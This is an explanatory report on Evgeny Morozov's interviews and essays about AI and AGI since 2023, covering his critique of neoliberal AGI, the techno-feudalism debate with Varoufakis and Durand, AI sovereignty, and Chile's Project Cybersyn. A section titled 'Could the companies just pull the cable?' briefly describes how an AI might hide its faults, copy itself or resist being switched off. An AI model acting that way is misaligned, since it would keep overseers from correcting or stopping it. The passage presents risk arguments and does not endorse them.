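# Evgeny Morozov's interviews and podcast appearances on AI and AGI since 2023

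## Who is Evgeny Morozov, and where has he spoken about AI since 2023?

Evgeny Morozov (born 1984) is a Belarusian writer and researcher on the politics of technology. He made his name with two books. *The Net Delusion* (2011) attacked many people's optimism at the time that the internet would promote freedom. *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) criticized what he calls solutionism, the habit of treating political problems as technical ones that products and markets can fix. He holds a doctorate in the history of science from Harvard and founded The Syllabus, an online platform for curating knowledge. Porchlight Books' *About Evgeny Morozov* also lists a senior editorship at the American magazine *The New Republic* and fellowships at Stanford and Georgetown.

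The word "solutionism" fits much of what he later objects to in AI. Carnegie Council's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the announcement of a talk he gave that April, describes the worry that "smart" devices and large stores of data would give people incentives to behave well, and that political and moral dilemmas would come to look like questions of efficiency. For example, an app that pays people to eat better might work without addressing why bad food is cheap.

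Since 2023 he has also made documentary podcasts, which explain why so many journalists wanted to talk to him. *The Santiago Boys* (2023) has nine parts and follows the engineers around Salvador Allende, Chile's socialist president until the coup of 1973, including their work on Project Cybersyn, a computer and telex system built to help manage nationalised firms. Morozov spent two years on it and drew on more than two hundred interviews. The transcripts on the podcast's website come from those interviews, in which he asks the questions. The second series, *A Sense of Rebellion* (June 2024), is about a private laboratory on Boston's waterfront in the 1960s and Warren Brodey, a psychiatrist who turned to technology there. Morozov describes it as, among other things, a history of the AI that might have been, and as the middle part of a trilogy on "tech rebels who failed".

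### The terms

After ChatGPT became widely available on 30 November 2022, magazines of every kind covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request. Molinari (2023) asked Morozov to define AI in *evgeny morozov*, an interview for the fashion and art magazine *Purple*. Morozov replied, "We inherited this clunky term from the Cold War," and traced its origin to military circles of the mid-1950s, where researchers wanted to automate mental tasks.

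Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower and more ambitious term than AI. It means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A program that only plays chess or only translates does not qualify, however well it performs. People can still disagree about how well the system must do each task and which people it has to match.

Existential risk here means the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. The phrase reached a wide public in May 2023, when more than 350 technology executives, researchers and academics signed a letter warning of it (Sánchez, 2023, *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*). The AI safety movement consists of people in companies, research institutes and campaigns who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. A person can expect AGI without fearing existential risk, though the two are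 often mentioned together.

Neoliberalism, the word Morozov relies on most, is the view and practice of extending markets and private firms into tasks once left to the state or society. The economist Friedrich Hayek, one of its chief thinkers, defended competition as a "discovery procedure", a way of finding out what people want and what can be made. Morozov takes that defence seriously and defines neoliberalism more broadly than many of its critics do. His essay *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, describes it as a project of "worldmaking" in which entrepreneurs build new worlds, consumers discover new tastes, and the market is credited with expanding what people can do. He connects neoliberalism with AI because of this broader meaning, which goes beyond privatisation and budget cuts.

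### The essays

Four essays form the written baseline for judging what he adds in conversation:

- *The Guardian*, 30 March 2023, "The problem with artificial intelligence? It's not artificial or intelligent". The headline holds the thesis, an objection to both words in the term. Nardelli (2023), a professor in Rome, passed the link to a mailing list the same day.
- *Le Monde diplomatique*, May 2023, "AI: the key battleground for Cold War 2.0?". Morozov looks for the military and geopolitical interests behind the AI race between the United States and China.
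- *The New York Times*, 30 June 2023, "The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence". This is his reply to the alarm over existential risk, and it puts neoliberalism at the centre of the danger.
- *Boston Review*, 4 December 2024. Morozov, Eno and colleagues (2024), in *The AI We Deserve*, turn from criticism to the question of what a utopian AI could be. Morozov wrote the lead essay. The musician Brian Eno, the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, were among those who responded.

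On Bluesky, Morozov (2025) announced an April 2025 essay on "oligarch-intellectuals", his name for technology billionaires who also want to be the thinkers of their age. In an August essay, he rejects techno-feudalism, the thesis that digital platforms have replaced capitalism with a feudal kind of economy. In November he criticised the talk of "sovereign AI" as empty. In *Socialism After AI*, he accuses his fellow socialists, and the theorist Aaron Benanav in particular, of treating technology as a neutral set of tools that better institutions could simply take over. A Spanish version, *El socialismo después de la IA* (Morozov, 2026), appeared in the journal *Nueva Sociedad* in August 2026.

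Morozov's newest piece, "Max Weber in Silicon Valley?", came out on 3 December 2026. Ganz (2026), in *Morozov on Politics and Capitalism; Iris Murdoch on Existentialism*, calls it a 400-page essay and admits he hasn't finished it. Most of the interviews below are from 2023, so Morozov's writing has moved on considerably from what he said in them.

### The interviews and podcasts

Most of the 2023 conversations grew out of the Chile podcast, which was new in July of that year, shortly before the fiftieth anniversary of the coup on 11 September. According to Simon Vázquez, who interviewed Morozov for the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* (*Evgeny Morozov: We Need a Nonmarket Modernist Project*), he toured Brazil, Chile and Argentina with the podcast and finished in New York. Veiga (2023) interviewed him on the same subject for the Argentine daily *Página/12*. The ivy.fm directory page *Podcasts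 about Morozov* reproduces the descriptions that accompanied each podcast episode.

In Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025), Morozov talks with the French economist Cédric Durand, whose work on techno-feudalism he has criticised. *Socialism after AI* (2026) is the London School of Economics' announcement of a public lecture there, chaired by the political philosopher Lea Ypi.

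The language column gives the language of the outlet, which need not be the one Morozov spoke.

| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Language | Subject | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2023 | *Future Histories*, Jan Groos | English | Alternatives to market competition as a way of discovering things | Audio; text in a 2025 book |
| 22 July 2023 | *This Machine Kills*, Jathan Sadowski and Edward Ongweso Jr. | English | *The Santiago Boys* and the myths about Cybersyn | Audio and description |
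| 1 September 2023 | Opera Mundi, *20 Minutos*, Breno Altman | Portuguese | Fifty years since the coup; Allende's government and technology | Recording and description |
| 11 September 2023 | *Il Mondo*, the daily podcast of *Internazionale* | Italian | The anniversary of the coup, from Santiago | Audio and description |
| 24 September 2023 | *Página/12*, Veiga | Spanish | Cybersyn, large technology firms and the state | Text, also in Portuguese translation |
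| Probably 2023; feed date 21 July 2025 | Anfibia, *Todo es Fake*, Tomás Pérez Vizzón | Spanish | *The Santiago Boys*; whether a left-wing AI is possible | Audio and description |
| Autumn and winter 2023 | *Purple*, Molinari | English | AI and the ideology of Silicon Valley | Opening extract |
| December 2023 | *Jacobin*, Vázquez | English | Chile's lessons for socialism and technology today | Introduction; the rest for subscribers |
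| 19 June 2024 | *This Machine Kills*, Sadowski and Ongweso | English | *A Sense of Rebellion* and the "lost futures of AI" | Audio and description |
| October 2025 | Doha Debates | English | Whether today's workers are free agents or serfs | Video |
| November 2025 | *Jacobin*, with Cédric Durand | English | Techno-feudalism, large technology firms and the state | Published text |
| 5 October 2026 (announced date) | London School of Economics, chaired by Lea Ypi | English | What AI reveals about gaps in socialist thought | Abstract |

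*Le Monde Diplomatique Brasil* (September 2023) and *The World Today*, the magazine of the London policy institute Chatham House, also interviewed him. He spoke in Vienna in June 2025, and Mingori (2025) names him among the speakers at a three-day series of debates on democracy in Genoa. The full number of appearances must be much higher. The website of *The Santiago Boys* lists about sixty items of press and radio coverage, from BBC Mundo to Croatian weeklies, but it gives no dates and mixes interviews with reviews and a ranking of the year's best podcasts.

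### Dates, translations and side subjects

The Anfibia episode is the only one with a doubtful date. Its feed entry is dated 21 July 2025, but according to its description, Morozov was visiting Argentina to present *The Santiago Boys*, and Vázquez already treated that tour as finished in December 2023. The description also doesn't mention *A Sense of Rebellion*, which had been out for a year by July 2025. A weaker clue is that the series was billed as a conversation every Tuesday, and 21 July 2025 was a Monday. Anfibia most likely recorded the conversation in 2023 and added it to the feed again later. The exact original date is unknown, and the episode is poor evidence of what he thought in 2025.

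AI is the announced main subject of only three entries: *Purple*, the second *This Machine Kills* episode and the London lecture. Elsewhere it tends to come up at the end, as a question about what Chile's experience could mean now. The 24-minute *Il Mondo* episode also includes a report on South Korean teachers. The conversations about Chile are still relevant, since he treats control over technology as one political problem whether the machine is a telex or a chatbot. But a passing remark to an interviewer who had come to talk about Allende deserves less weight than an argument he developed over several pages.

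The two *This Machine Kills* conversations together last more than four hours, but their published descriptions are only a paragraph each. Podcasters write these descriptions to attract listeners, so they are good evidence of what a conversation was about but poor evidence of what the guest argued. The same podcast's episode of 6 May 2023 is easy to mistake for an appearance, but in it the hosts discussed his *Le Monde diplomatique* essay without him. The *Future Histories* conversation is better documented because a version of it appeared in print in *Creative Construction*, a 2025 collection on democratic economic planning that Groos edited with Christoph Sorg.

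The translated interviews are a more reliable guide to Morozov's argument than to his wording. Veiga's interview appeared in Spanish, and a Brazilian university institute published it in Portuguese two days later, so a striking phrase in the Portuguese text may be partly the translator's. The English texts are a better guide to Morozov's exact words.

When Morozov was touring South America in September 2023, ChatGPT was less than ten months old. Anything he said then about the abilities of AI systems concerned much weaker technology than people use in December 2026. His claims about who owns AI, who pays for it and what its makers believe have become outdated more slowly.

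In 2025, Morozov shared the floor with other speakers in the Doha debate and the *Jacobin* discussion, whereas most of his 2023 interviewers were curious about his podcast and had little reason to press him. He called the Doha event one of the "most contentious" debates he had done in recent years, but its subject was feudalism and work, so the strongest objections to his view of AGI were not the main focus.

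## Why does he object to building AGI?

Morozov doesn't treat AI as a single thing that people can be for or against. When Veiga asked how he would explain it to ordinary people, he answered that speaking of AI in general is a mistake, like speaking of the economy in general. He distinguished popular, monopoly and market economies, each with good and bad sides. He called today's AI "very neoliberal" and said it follows the capitalist demands of Silicon Valley.

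His complaint to Molinari about a clunky Cold War term fits with this, since he thinks AI's funders shape much of its character. He had made this argument in his 2023 *Guardian* essay, *The problem with artificial intelligence?* The military funded much of the early research, and so, he argues, we still picture intelligence as the kind that helps in battle, mainly pattern matching. His example is neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT, which the military used early on to find ships in aerial photographs.

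The linguist Emily Bender distrusts the label for a different reason. Bender (2026) argues that chess programs, translators and protein-folding systems are separate, purpose-built tools, and that using one name for all of them helps companies sell the illusion of a single flexible machine. Morozov's objection would still apply if one system did all these jobs, because he would still ask who owned it and what sort of economy it served. He can therefore reject AGI and still want AI run by public institutions.

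### The Trojan horse

He gave his fullest account of the objection to Lima (2023), for *Le Monde Diplomatique Brasil*. Silicon Valley, he said, presents AGI as dangerous but worth building if we take care of the existential risks. Morozov thinks it isn't worth building, because he sees it as a Trojan horse for a wider neoliberal transformation of the state. He expects that transformation to go like this:

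1. Governments hand private firms more of the power to solve public problems.
2. Citizens carry more of the responsibility for coping with those problems.
3. People stop asking what caused the problems.
4. Policy shrinks to softening the effects, usually by bringing in more markets.

He gave Lima no worked example, but one from his *New York Times* essay fits. In 2017 a technology venture tried to improve commuting on a Chicago subway line by rewarding riders for avoiding peak hours. Riders received a small payment for using a bad service at a different time of day. According to Morozov, the venture's creators thought that structural changes such as more public funding were too difficult, so the reasons for the line's decline were not discussed.

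The Chicago example did not involve AGI, but Morozov argues that AGI would extend the pattern to everything, since it is "unbounded in its scope and ambition" and no government service would be immune to its promise. He also thinks the promise can do harm before the technology exists. Theranos, a start-up that claimed to have revolutionised blood testing, had victims even though its technology never worked.

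Morozov expects AGI companies to do to public agencies what Uber did to some towns. Investors paid for implausibly cheap rides, the towns came to rely on them in place of buses and trains, and then prices rose. Santini, Souza and Foletto (2023), reporting on his visit to São Paulo, quote him making the argument more briefly to the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*: private companies are selling enormous digital infrastructures back to public institutions and citizens.

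The third step needs more support than he gives it. A city can pay riders to travel later and also spend more on its trains. His argument holds only if the cheap fix makes the expensive one less likely, and Morozov offers no evidence that it did so in Chicago. The effect is plausible, because politicians feel less pressure to fund trains that are less crowded. But it needs evidence in each case, and for some problems, such as a disease with a cheap cure, people mostly want the effects treated.

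### What he adds to the essay

In the essay Morozov attacks "A.G.I.-ism", the belief that AGI is inevitable and, once safe, good for everyone. He says it shares three biases with neoliberalism: that private actors outperform public ones, that adapting to reality beats transforming it, and that efficiency matters more than social concerns. He also raised the first two with Lima, but not the third. Against the third, the essay gives the examples of a university that quietly funds a Renaissance history class for a handful of students and a newspaper that pays for a report on distant corruption that hardly anyone reads. He doubts that a system trained on annual reports could work out why they do this.

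Morozov had once warned of an "algorithmic state" that would govern on autopilot. He told Lima that, on reflection, the neoliberal market state already is one. In Hayek's picture, the market is an algorithm that matches supply and demand, while people merely react to it. Morozov thinks this explains why so many neoliberals celebrate cryptocurrencies, and he cited the wish of Javier Milei, then running for president of Argentina, to abolish the central bank. On this view, handing public decisions to AGI would continue what the neoliberal state already does.

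His account of motives also hardened over the summer. In June he wrote that the link between AGI and neoliberalism was "unbeknown to its proponents". In late September he told José Eduardo Bernardes of *Brasil de Fato* that there was clearly a plan to get privatisation moving, with AI built into education, health and transport, and that this was why Silicon Valley kept talking about AGI. The interview appeared in Portuguese, so a single word like "plan" is weak evidence of his exact meaning. Still, accusing people of having a plan is different from accusing them of holding an ideology without noticing, and requires different evidence.

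### OpenAI, the open letters and the safety movement

He says little about any of these in the interviews. The main exception is the same conversation with Bernardes, who mentioned that the owners of some AI projects had asked for a pause because they feared losing control. A Brazilian specialist had told Bernardes that these owners wanted a truce because they were losing the race. Morozov didn't take up that theory or say whether he would have backed a pause. He said the future of AI depends on how much resistance the big technology companies meet.

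Bernardes then asked whether we risk losing control of AI. Morozov replied that we do if capitalism controls it, and that capitalism does control it. But he dismissed the idea that AI could take on a logic of its own as a fantasy Silicon Valley had invented to distract us from the fact that its companies are in charge. He said that AI has no agency and that the companies could kill it tomorrow by pulling the cable. This goes well beyond the essay, where he wrote that AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat".

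The March 2023 letter, as The Free Press described it, called for an immediate pause on training any system more powerful than the then-current ChatGPT. Morozov called its goal "laudable" in the *Guardian*, then suggested spending the six-month pause on retiring the term "artificial intelligence" and rereading *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. He objected in the *New York Times* to a proposed "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety" because it assumed there was no alternative to AGI. He would rather the government fund a Manhattan Project for culture and education.

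In *Salvador Allende quiso crear una internet socialista*, an interview with the Argentine outlet Cenital, he said that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its systems on publicly funded, open-access academic work. He argued that countries therefore pay twice, once to produce the data and again to buy the services, and compared this with exporting lithium and importing the batteries. In the essay, he wrote that OpenAI had taken billions from Microsoft, was considering raising another $100 billion, and would have to earn it all back before anyone saw the "abundance" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

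### The replies

Walter Donway, writing for the free-market site Econlib, complained that the *New York Times* essay is really an attack on capitalism, with AI as the occasion. He argued that a few disappointing start-ups prove nothing about markets, which have supplied transport, food, medicines and housing on a scale no earlier society managed. He added that AI companies can't force their products on public institutions, and that he had seen no particular evidence that their founders were more neoliberal than other businesspeople.

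Donway is right about how Morozov's argument is built. Someone who thinks private firms usually serve the public better has no reason to share Morozov's fear, and he spends little of the essay trying to persuade them. Donway's point about force is weaker. Towns came to rely on Uber without being forced to, and Morozov worries about what a buyer can do once it depends on the seller.

Part of his case doesn't require any view of neoliberalism, since even someone who believes in markets can accept that a company raising money has reasons to call its product inevitable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of imminent AGI skews debates about AI's effects on society and makes the present course look inevitable. A contributor to the Boston Review forum on his later essay adds that financial speculation distorts the industry's messages,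 and that AI will pursue whatever values people build into it.

Sánchez, who summarised the *New York Times* essay for a Mexican university project, accepted Morozov's critique but still concluded that we should watch the potential existential risks closely. These views are consistent, because the claim that even safe AGI isn't worth building leaves open whether AGI is safe. A supporter of a pause could agree with all four steps of the Trojan horse argument and count them as a further reason to stop. Some people on the left also support a pause, and La Verità (2026) lists Bernie Sanders among the American politicians who favour a moratorium.

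### Could the companies just pull the cable?

The case for existential risk doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious and having desires. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, so a system may end up pursuing something nobody intended. Ferguson, a historian, gives the example of an AI told to halt climate change that concludes the best way is to wipe out humanity. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it if nobody switches it off. A capable enough system would therefore have reason to hide its faults, copy itself elsewhere or make itself hard to do without. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic researchers, expects that if anyone builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die soon afterwards. Many safety advocates put the odds far lower but still want to slow AI development, because extinction can't be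 undone.

But pulling the cable works only if the owners notice the trouble in time, can reach every copy, and are willing to accept the consequences. Morozov himself gives reasons to doubt that they would be willing. He predicts that AGI companies will need to recover enormous investments and that welfare offices, hospitals and police departments will come to depend on their services. If he's right, switching the system off would be very hard.

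The claim that Silicon Valley invented the danger as a distraction doesn't fit the history well. Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a safety lecture, that the early talks about founding OpenAI were all about safety, and that Anthropic began as a splinter group who thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough. Some of the people raising the alarm have also left the companies, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom the broadcaster GZERO interviewed for *OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo on superintelligence and existential risk of AI*. Companies may still find the fear useful, since a founder can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also benefit from that belief when raising money.

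In April 2026, however, Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because its leaders were so worried about the model's hacking ability, as the magazine Dispatches recounts in *AI and Its Discontents*. Only selected corporations got it, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. According to the magazine, the executives also worried that the most advanced systems might escape human control.

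Morozov could fairly say that the delay shows who is in charge, since Anthropic's leaders decided who got the model and included some of the biggest technology companies. The delay is also weak evidence about loss of control, because Anthropic held Mythos back over its hacking ability. But companies don't normally withhold a new product from most of their customers to keep up a distraction.

### "AI will never get there"

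In the *Guardian* essay Morozov also predicted that AI will never become intelligent. He repeated the line that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, which Pieranni's *The false impartiality of an instrument of domination* credits to Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*. To support the second half, he argued that intelligence requires generalising as well as matching patterns, as when Marcel Duchamp looked at a urinal and saw a work of art. In his view, that kind of generalising takes emotion, and emotion takes a sense of history, injury or nostalgia, which machines can't have, so "AI will never get there". He asked ChatGPT which of today's objects Duchamp would pick, got smartphones, electric scooters and face masks, and concluded that it was a predictable statistical machine.

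Morozov's argument that machines can't generalise because they lack emotions has aged badly. In a 2026 paper for a Brazilian institute, Fortes and Cocco single out mathematics as the field where AI's progress is hardest to deny, because mathematical results have to survive proof and correction. They cite the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who reported being "deeply impressed" by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Research in mathematics takes a good deal of generalising, so either machines have the emotions that Morozov denied them or, much more likely, this sort of generalising doesn't need them.

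Morozov can fall back on the claim that intelligence means felt understanding. That may be true, but it no longer tells us what AI can't do. He has also moved somewhat away from the view that AI is a predictable machine, granting in *Socialism After AI* that the word "generative" names "a genuine instability".

The "not artificial" half of his claim has held up better. He meant that these systems draw their strength from the work of artists, programmers and writers, which companies appropriate. Better models don't weaken that point, and his complaint to Cenital that countries pay twice also rests on it.

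His political claim has never depended on AI being weak. He said that the promise of AGI can reshape public services even if AGI doesn't exist, and a technology that works gives governments better reasons to buy it than Theranos did. He doesn't discuss that refusing a working technology can also do more harm. A hospital that turns down a useful system to stay independent may deny its patients a benefit.

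Recent events bear out Morozov's view that the decisive questions are political, but they differ from his account, in which private firms hollow out the state from inside. In February 2026 Anthropic balked at the Trump administration's wish to use its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position but within days made a deal for OpenAI to take its place. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* discuss this reversal in *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* (2026). In this case the government had its own aims and turned to another supplier when the first one objected.

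## Who does he say holds power over AI?

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with OpenAI within days, but by Morozov's account it could not have done without Silicon Valley as a whole. He told Veiga in September 2023 that the Pentagon cannot confront China unless the technology companies take part. He said this in a broader answer about the companies' place in the economy. He calls them a "meta-infrastructure" because they supply digital means of production that other industries need.

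He says their hold comes from competition among their customers. If one insurer uses AI to process claims and cuts its prices, its rivals lose business until they do the same, and then none of them can afford to stop. Morozov listed AI, cloud computing (storage and processing power rented over the internet), 5G and microchips as things companies have to adopt because they must keep cutting costs.

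Morozov grants that these tools are the most efficient way to produce, so customers have a real reason to depend on them. But that need alone doesn't make a supplier powerful. Every office needs paper, yet paper mills don't run the economy, because an office can always buy from another mill. His claim therefore depends on how few companies can supply the chips, data centres and models, and on how easily customers can leave them.

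### Free of Google, but not of the banks

Morozov sees the power of the American state behind the companies. He told Lima that they are American because the United States dominates the world politically and turns that dominance into economic power, most recently in technology. He wants parliaments to regulate the companies as they regulate telephone companies and newspapers, but he thinks any debate about the companies' future is also about geopolitics and which economic model a country wants.

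This is why he objects when governments pursue only technological sovereignty, a country's ability to choose and run its own technology without depending on foreign firms. He said it is useless without economic sovereignty, and asked what the point is of getting free of Google if you still depend on J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

He didn't explain to Lima how the banks would get in the way, but it would most likely be through debt. A government that had built a public cloud could run short of money and ask for a loan, and the lenders could demand spending cuts and privatisation in return. The cloud would be an obvious thing to sell. Portugal accepted terms of that kind from the IMF and the European Union after the 2008 financial crisis, as Benoît Bréville recalls in *Le Monde diplomatique* (2025). "Useless" is still too strong, since a country in debt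 to the IMF is better off if no foreign supplier can shut down its tax office's computer systems.

By late 2025 many governments had taken up the word "sovereignty". A summit in Berlin that November produced a declaration on European digital sovereignty and more than €12 billion in announced investments and partnerships, according to theCUBE Research. The same month, Morozov published "Sovereignty for sale", an essay against the empty talk of "sovereign AI". The consultancy Deloitte reports that the chipmaker Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of AI chips for sovereign data centres in 2025, twice as much as the year before. Two studies of this trade followed: *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares it with earlier struggles over oil, and Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale*, which has the same title as Morozov's essay.

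He went into detail in ALAI's *Pax Silica* (February 2026), an essay for a Latin American magazine. Pax Silica is the Trump administration's alliance of countries that hold key positions in the supply of chips, minerals and energy, among them Japan, Britain, Israel and Qatar. Morozov writes that for years Washington posed as a referee while American firms "happened" to dominate chips and clouds, and that it has now stopped pretending. He concludes that the United States is selling dependence, and cites a July 2025 presidential order to export American AI in complete packages, from hardware to applications, and the commerce secretary's remark that selling China enough chips would get its developers addicted to American technology.

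Morozov's example of empty sovereignty is Argentina. In October 2025, OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a $25 billion data centre there. Argentina would provide land, energy and permits, while control over the models, the cloud and the rules would stay abroad. Morozov says this reduces sovereignty to the right to host other people's machines.

The argument is much the same as the one he made to Lima, except that the banks have lost their place in it. He writes that Washington once governed other countries through banks and customs houses, then through oil companies and the market in American government debt, and now through the things AI needs. A French case supports the change. theCUBE Research reports that Mistral, France's leading AI company, borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, to build a "sovereign" data centre outside Paris,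 and planned to fill it with 13,800 Nvidia processors. This reverses his 2023 example, because Mistral did without J.P. Morgan but still needed an American supplier.

Brookings (2026), a Washington policy institute, draws a milder conclusion. It argues that AI depends on research, supply chains and data from all over the world, so no country can separate entirely, and governments should learn to manage their interdependence. Morozov thinks most governments already do this, whereas Beijing treats dependence as a weakness and acts on it. He admits that other countries would find this hard to copy and that refusing dependence is painful. So for a country the size of Portugal or Chile, he and Brookings may disagree more about terminology than about what is possible.

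### Capitalism or techno-feudalism?

The few companies that control machinery everyone else needs are sometimes compared to feudal lords, and Morozov once made the comparison himself. *Neofeudalism*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes him describing the dominance of the technology giants as a "hyper-modern form of feudalism". He later changed his mind, and in 2022 he opened the present dispute with *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, an essay in *New Left Review* in which he complained that left and right had come to share the same feudal picture of the new economy.

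Marxists usually distinguish feudalism from capitalism by how the powerful get their income. A feudal lord takes part of the peasants' produce by force or legal right, while a capitalist needs no such force because people without land or savings must work for wages. By that definition, a company that makes its money from political favours and monopoly looks rather feudal. Morozov rejects the definition as too narrow. In *No, It's Not Techno-Feudalism. It's Still Capitalism* (2023), the published version of a podcast conversation with Dan Denvir, he argues that dispossession and coercion have always been central to capitalism.

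The best-known opponent is Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, who holds that capitalism is already dead. In *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, Varoufakis (2026) blames its death on what he calls cloud capital, networks of machines that produce no commodities but extract rent by dealing with us directly, outside any real market. He sees users of Amazon or Facebook as serfs who supply data for nothing, and ordinary businesses there as vassals who pay for access to customers.

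Morozov's reply, in the August 2025 issue of *Le Monde diplomatique*, is mostly about Amazon. Its cloud division brings in only 17% of the company's revenue but 58% of its operating profit. He says that Netflix, which pays Amazon an estimated $1 billion a year for cloud services, is buying machinery, as a factory would. Amazon planned to invest another $100 billion in 2025, almost all of it in AI infrastructure, and he contrasts this with feudal lords, who collected their rents with less effort. He also accuses Varoufakis of nostalgia for an older capitalism in which the best product won.

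Morozov is right about the cloud business. Varoufakis's theory fits a free social network better than a company that rents out processors by the hour. It also fits Amazon's shop better, where sellers typically pay a fee of 15% and some report paying 40% of their revenue. Morozov answers that sellers get robots, warehouses and same-day delivery in return. Those services explain why sellers pay a fee, but not why it is so high.

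Morozov argued that competition in AI is ruthless and no monopolist is safe, and his most vivid evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025 its cheap model wiped about $600 billion off Nvidia's market value within hours. A price war followed, in which OpenAI cut the price of its flagship model o3 by 80%. But low prices don't prove that monopolists are at risk, because a company can use them to make customers dependent on it, as his own example of Uber's cheap rides shows.

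Morozov himself tells the DeepSeek story differently in *Pax Silica*, with a focus on states. He argues that American export controls may slow China down but also make it more determined to do without American chips. The essay also describes a fusion of state and capital, a "monopolistic world", and countries competing in submission, phrases that would suit his opponents. He hasn't adopted their theory, but the two sides are closer than the insults suggest.

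### Durand's answer

Cédric Durand makes the stronger case against Morozov, partly because he concedes more. In *Scouting capital's frontiers*, Durand (2022) accepts that technology companies invest heavily and that newcomers can overthrow them, as Facebook overthrew MySpace. He also doesn't think we have returned to the Middle Ages, since peasants worked in small units and people today depend on one another for nearly everything. But he argues that the levy has come back. A platform gets better as more people use it, so users gather in one place, and its owner learns enough about them to steer what they do. The owner can then charge for access to social and economic life, and Durand compares this income to a road toll. He doesn't see heavy investment as an objection to his argument, because companies invest to gain this control.

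Unlike Morozov, he also offers a test: the system will have changed when this kind of appropriation outweighs ordinary capitalist exploitation. In 2022 he admitted that the answer was still uncertain. The test remains hard to apply because there is no agreed way to divide Amazon's income into tolls and payment for services.

Durand's second reply, *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025), came after the August essay. In it, he accuses Morozov of watching the companies and ignoring the economy around them. He argues that if capitalism were doing what it does best, investment and productivity would be growing quickly. Instead, private net investment in the United States, Britain and the euro area collapsed after 2008 and never recovered, and productivity growth has been slowing since the mid-1990s. He compares the companies' enormous spending to feudal lords' attempts to outdo one another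 with fortifications.

The fortifications are a good reply to Morozov, who treats heavy investment as proof of capitalism. It can't be proof if feudal lords also invested heavily. The figures for the whole economy are weaker evidence. Durand himself says that stagnation may have many causes, and a capitalist economy can grow slowly. Durand's data series also end in 2024, before much of the spending on AI.

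Morozov's own definition of capitalism is hard to disprove, because if capitalism has always included coercion, a company that extorts is as capitalist as one that invests. In the August essay he accepts a fairer test: Amazon is capitalist if its power comes from investment, scale and network effects, and feudal if it comes from hoarding data and extorting rent. By that test, most of Amazon is capitalist. But network effects are also the source of Durand's toll, so the two men can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to call Amazon capitalist or feudal.

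He also debated the question at the Doha Debates in October 2025 and with Durand in *Jacobin* the following month. In the *Jacobin* discussion, Susan Watkins, the editor of *New Left Review*, asked the two men whether the billionaires at Donald Trump's inauguration had captured the state or had come to offer it tribute.

### Chips, money and open models

Events since then support the second reading, at least in Washington. The American government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and blocked access to its Fable model. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, other countries worried less about what Fable could do than about an American "kill switch". This supports what Morozov told Lima about state power and counts against Durand's prediction that the technology giants would soon make political institutions irrelevant. Durand also expected countries without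 their own technology to become a new kind of colony, and on that he and Morozov agree.

The money going into AI also fits Morozov's view, since investing in a company in the hope of profit is thoroughly capitalist. He wrote in *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI had raised $17 billion in its first two years and was burning through $1 billion a month. But the size of that sum also supports Durand's argument, made in 2022, that scale was an almost insurmountable barrier for smaller firms. Few companies can raise $17 billion, and the rest will have to rent from them.

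The models may be easier to match. Morozov's *Pax Silica* puts the cost of the computing used to train one DeepSeek model at less than $6 million. Chinese developers also offer open-weight models. Anyone, including a government, can download and run one, and nobody can withdraw it afterward. A company that charges for its model has to keep ahead of the free ones, which is the kind of competition Morozov described. According to UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues that the quarrel is already making some countries consider building their own AI on Chinese open-source code.

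But the government still needs computing capacity to run it. Companies outside the United States and China manage only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, and Deloitte expects that share to double by 2030. Here the evidence favours Durand, because computing capacity, unlike a model, can't be downloaded. It also supports Morozov's idea of a meta-infrastructure, though more for chips and computing than for the models that he and his interviewers usually discussed.

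## What kind of AI does he want instead?

The alternative Morozov describes most often is Project Cybersyn, which needed very little computing capacity. It had two computers and a telex network, which carried typed messages over telecommunications lines. Morozov told Cenital that the project had a practical aim, which was to help the Chilean state run the companies it had just taken over. He described some admirers' talk of a "socialist internet" as an urban legend.

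### Chile's missing managers

By 1971 Allende's government had nationalised hundreds of firms and didn't have enough people to manage them. In *Evgeny Morozov, essayiste*, an interview for *Le Monde*, Morozov told Bherer (2023) that Washington made the shortage worse by encouraging Chilean managers to move to North America, and that it also held up deliveries of new technology and spare parts. Fernando Flores, a young official at CORFO, the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of how systems correct themselves through feedback, to managing organisations. He had learned many of his methods at a large steel company and, as Morozov told Veiga, had no ties to Chile or to the left.

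In the system they designed, each factory tracked ten variables, using a model that its own workers had developed. Staff sent the figures by telex to a central computer in Santiago, where Beer's software looked for departures from the normal range. For example, if a textile mill's stock of cotton dropped unusually fast, someone could send more before the looms stopped. For bigger decisions, seven people, including managers, workers and trade unionists, would meet in an operations room with screens on the walls and buttons in the armrests of the chairs.

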